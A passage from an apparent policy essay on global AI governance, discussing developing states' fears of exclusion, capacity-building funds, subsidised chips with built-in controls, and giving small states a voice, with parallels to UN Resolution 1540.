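Several governments already worry about exclusion. Pakistan told the Security Council in September 2026 that slowing frontier AI "must not become a new form of gatekeeping", Jahangir and Hendrix report. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo supported a proposed capacity-building fund. Nigeria objected to letting fear determine its technological future. The preamble to Resolution 1540, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), addresses a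 similar concern by affirming that preventing proliferation should not hamper peaceful cooperation.

It would be better to offer the island something it already wants. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests that development banks could subsidise chips for health systems, farm advice and schools, with controls built into the chips. More than 20 countries, including China, have agreed to contribute to a UN-supported network for AI capacity-building, according to Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026). Donors could use such a programme to pay for the island's contact point and a share of a regional engineer. The record of security assistance suggests that they should pay salaries for years rather than rely on short courses.

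Small states also want a say in the rules. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* counts 118 UN members that took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, argues in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* that discussions of AI governance are legitimate only if the Global South has an equal voice. Barbados said that every state should have the chance to shape the rules.

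Giving states with no AI industry a say in the negotiations would be fairer, and it would help negotiators learn which duties a small ministry can carry out. It might not improve compliance much on its own, since Pakistan and India passed laws to carry out resolution 1540 despite objecting to how the Security Council had made it.
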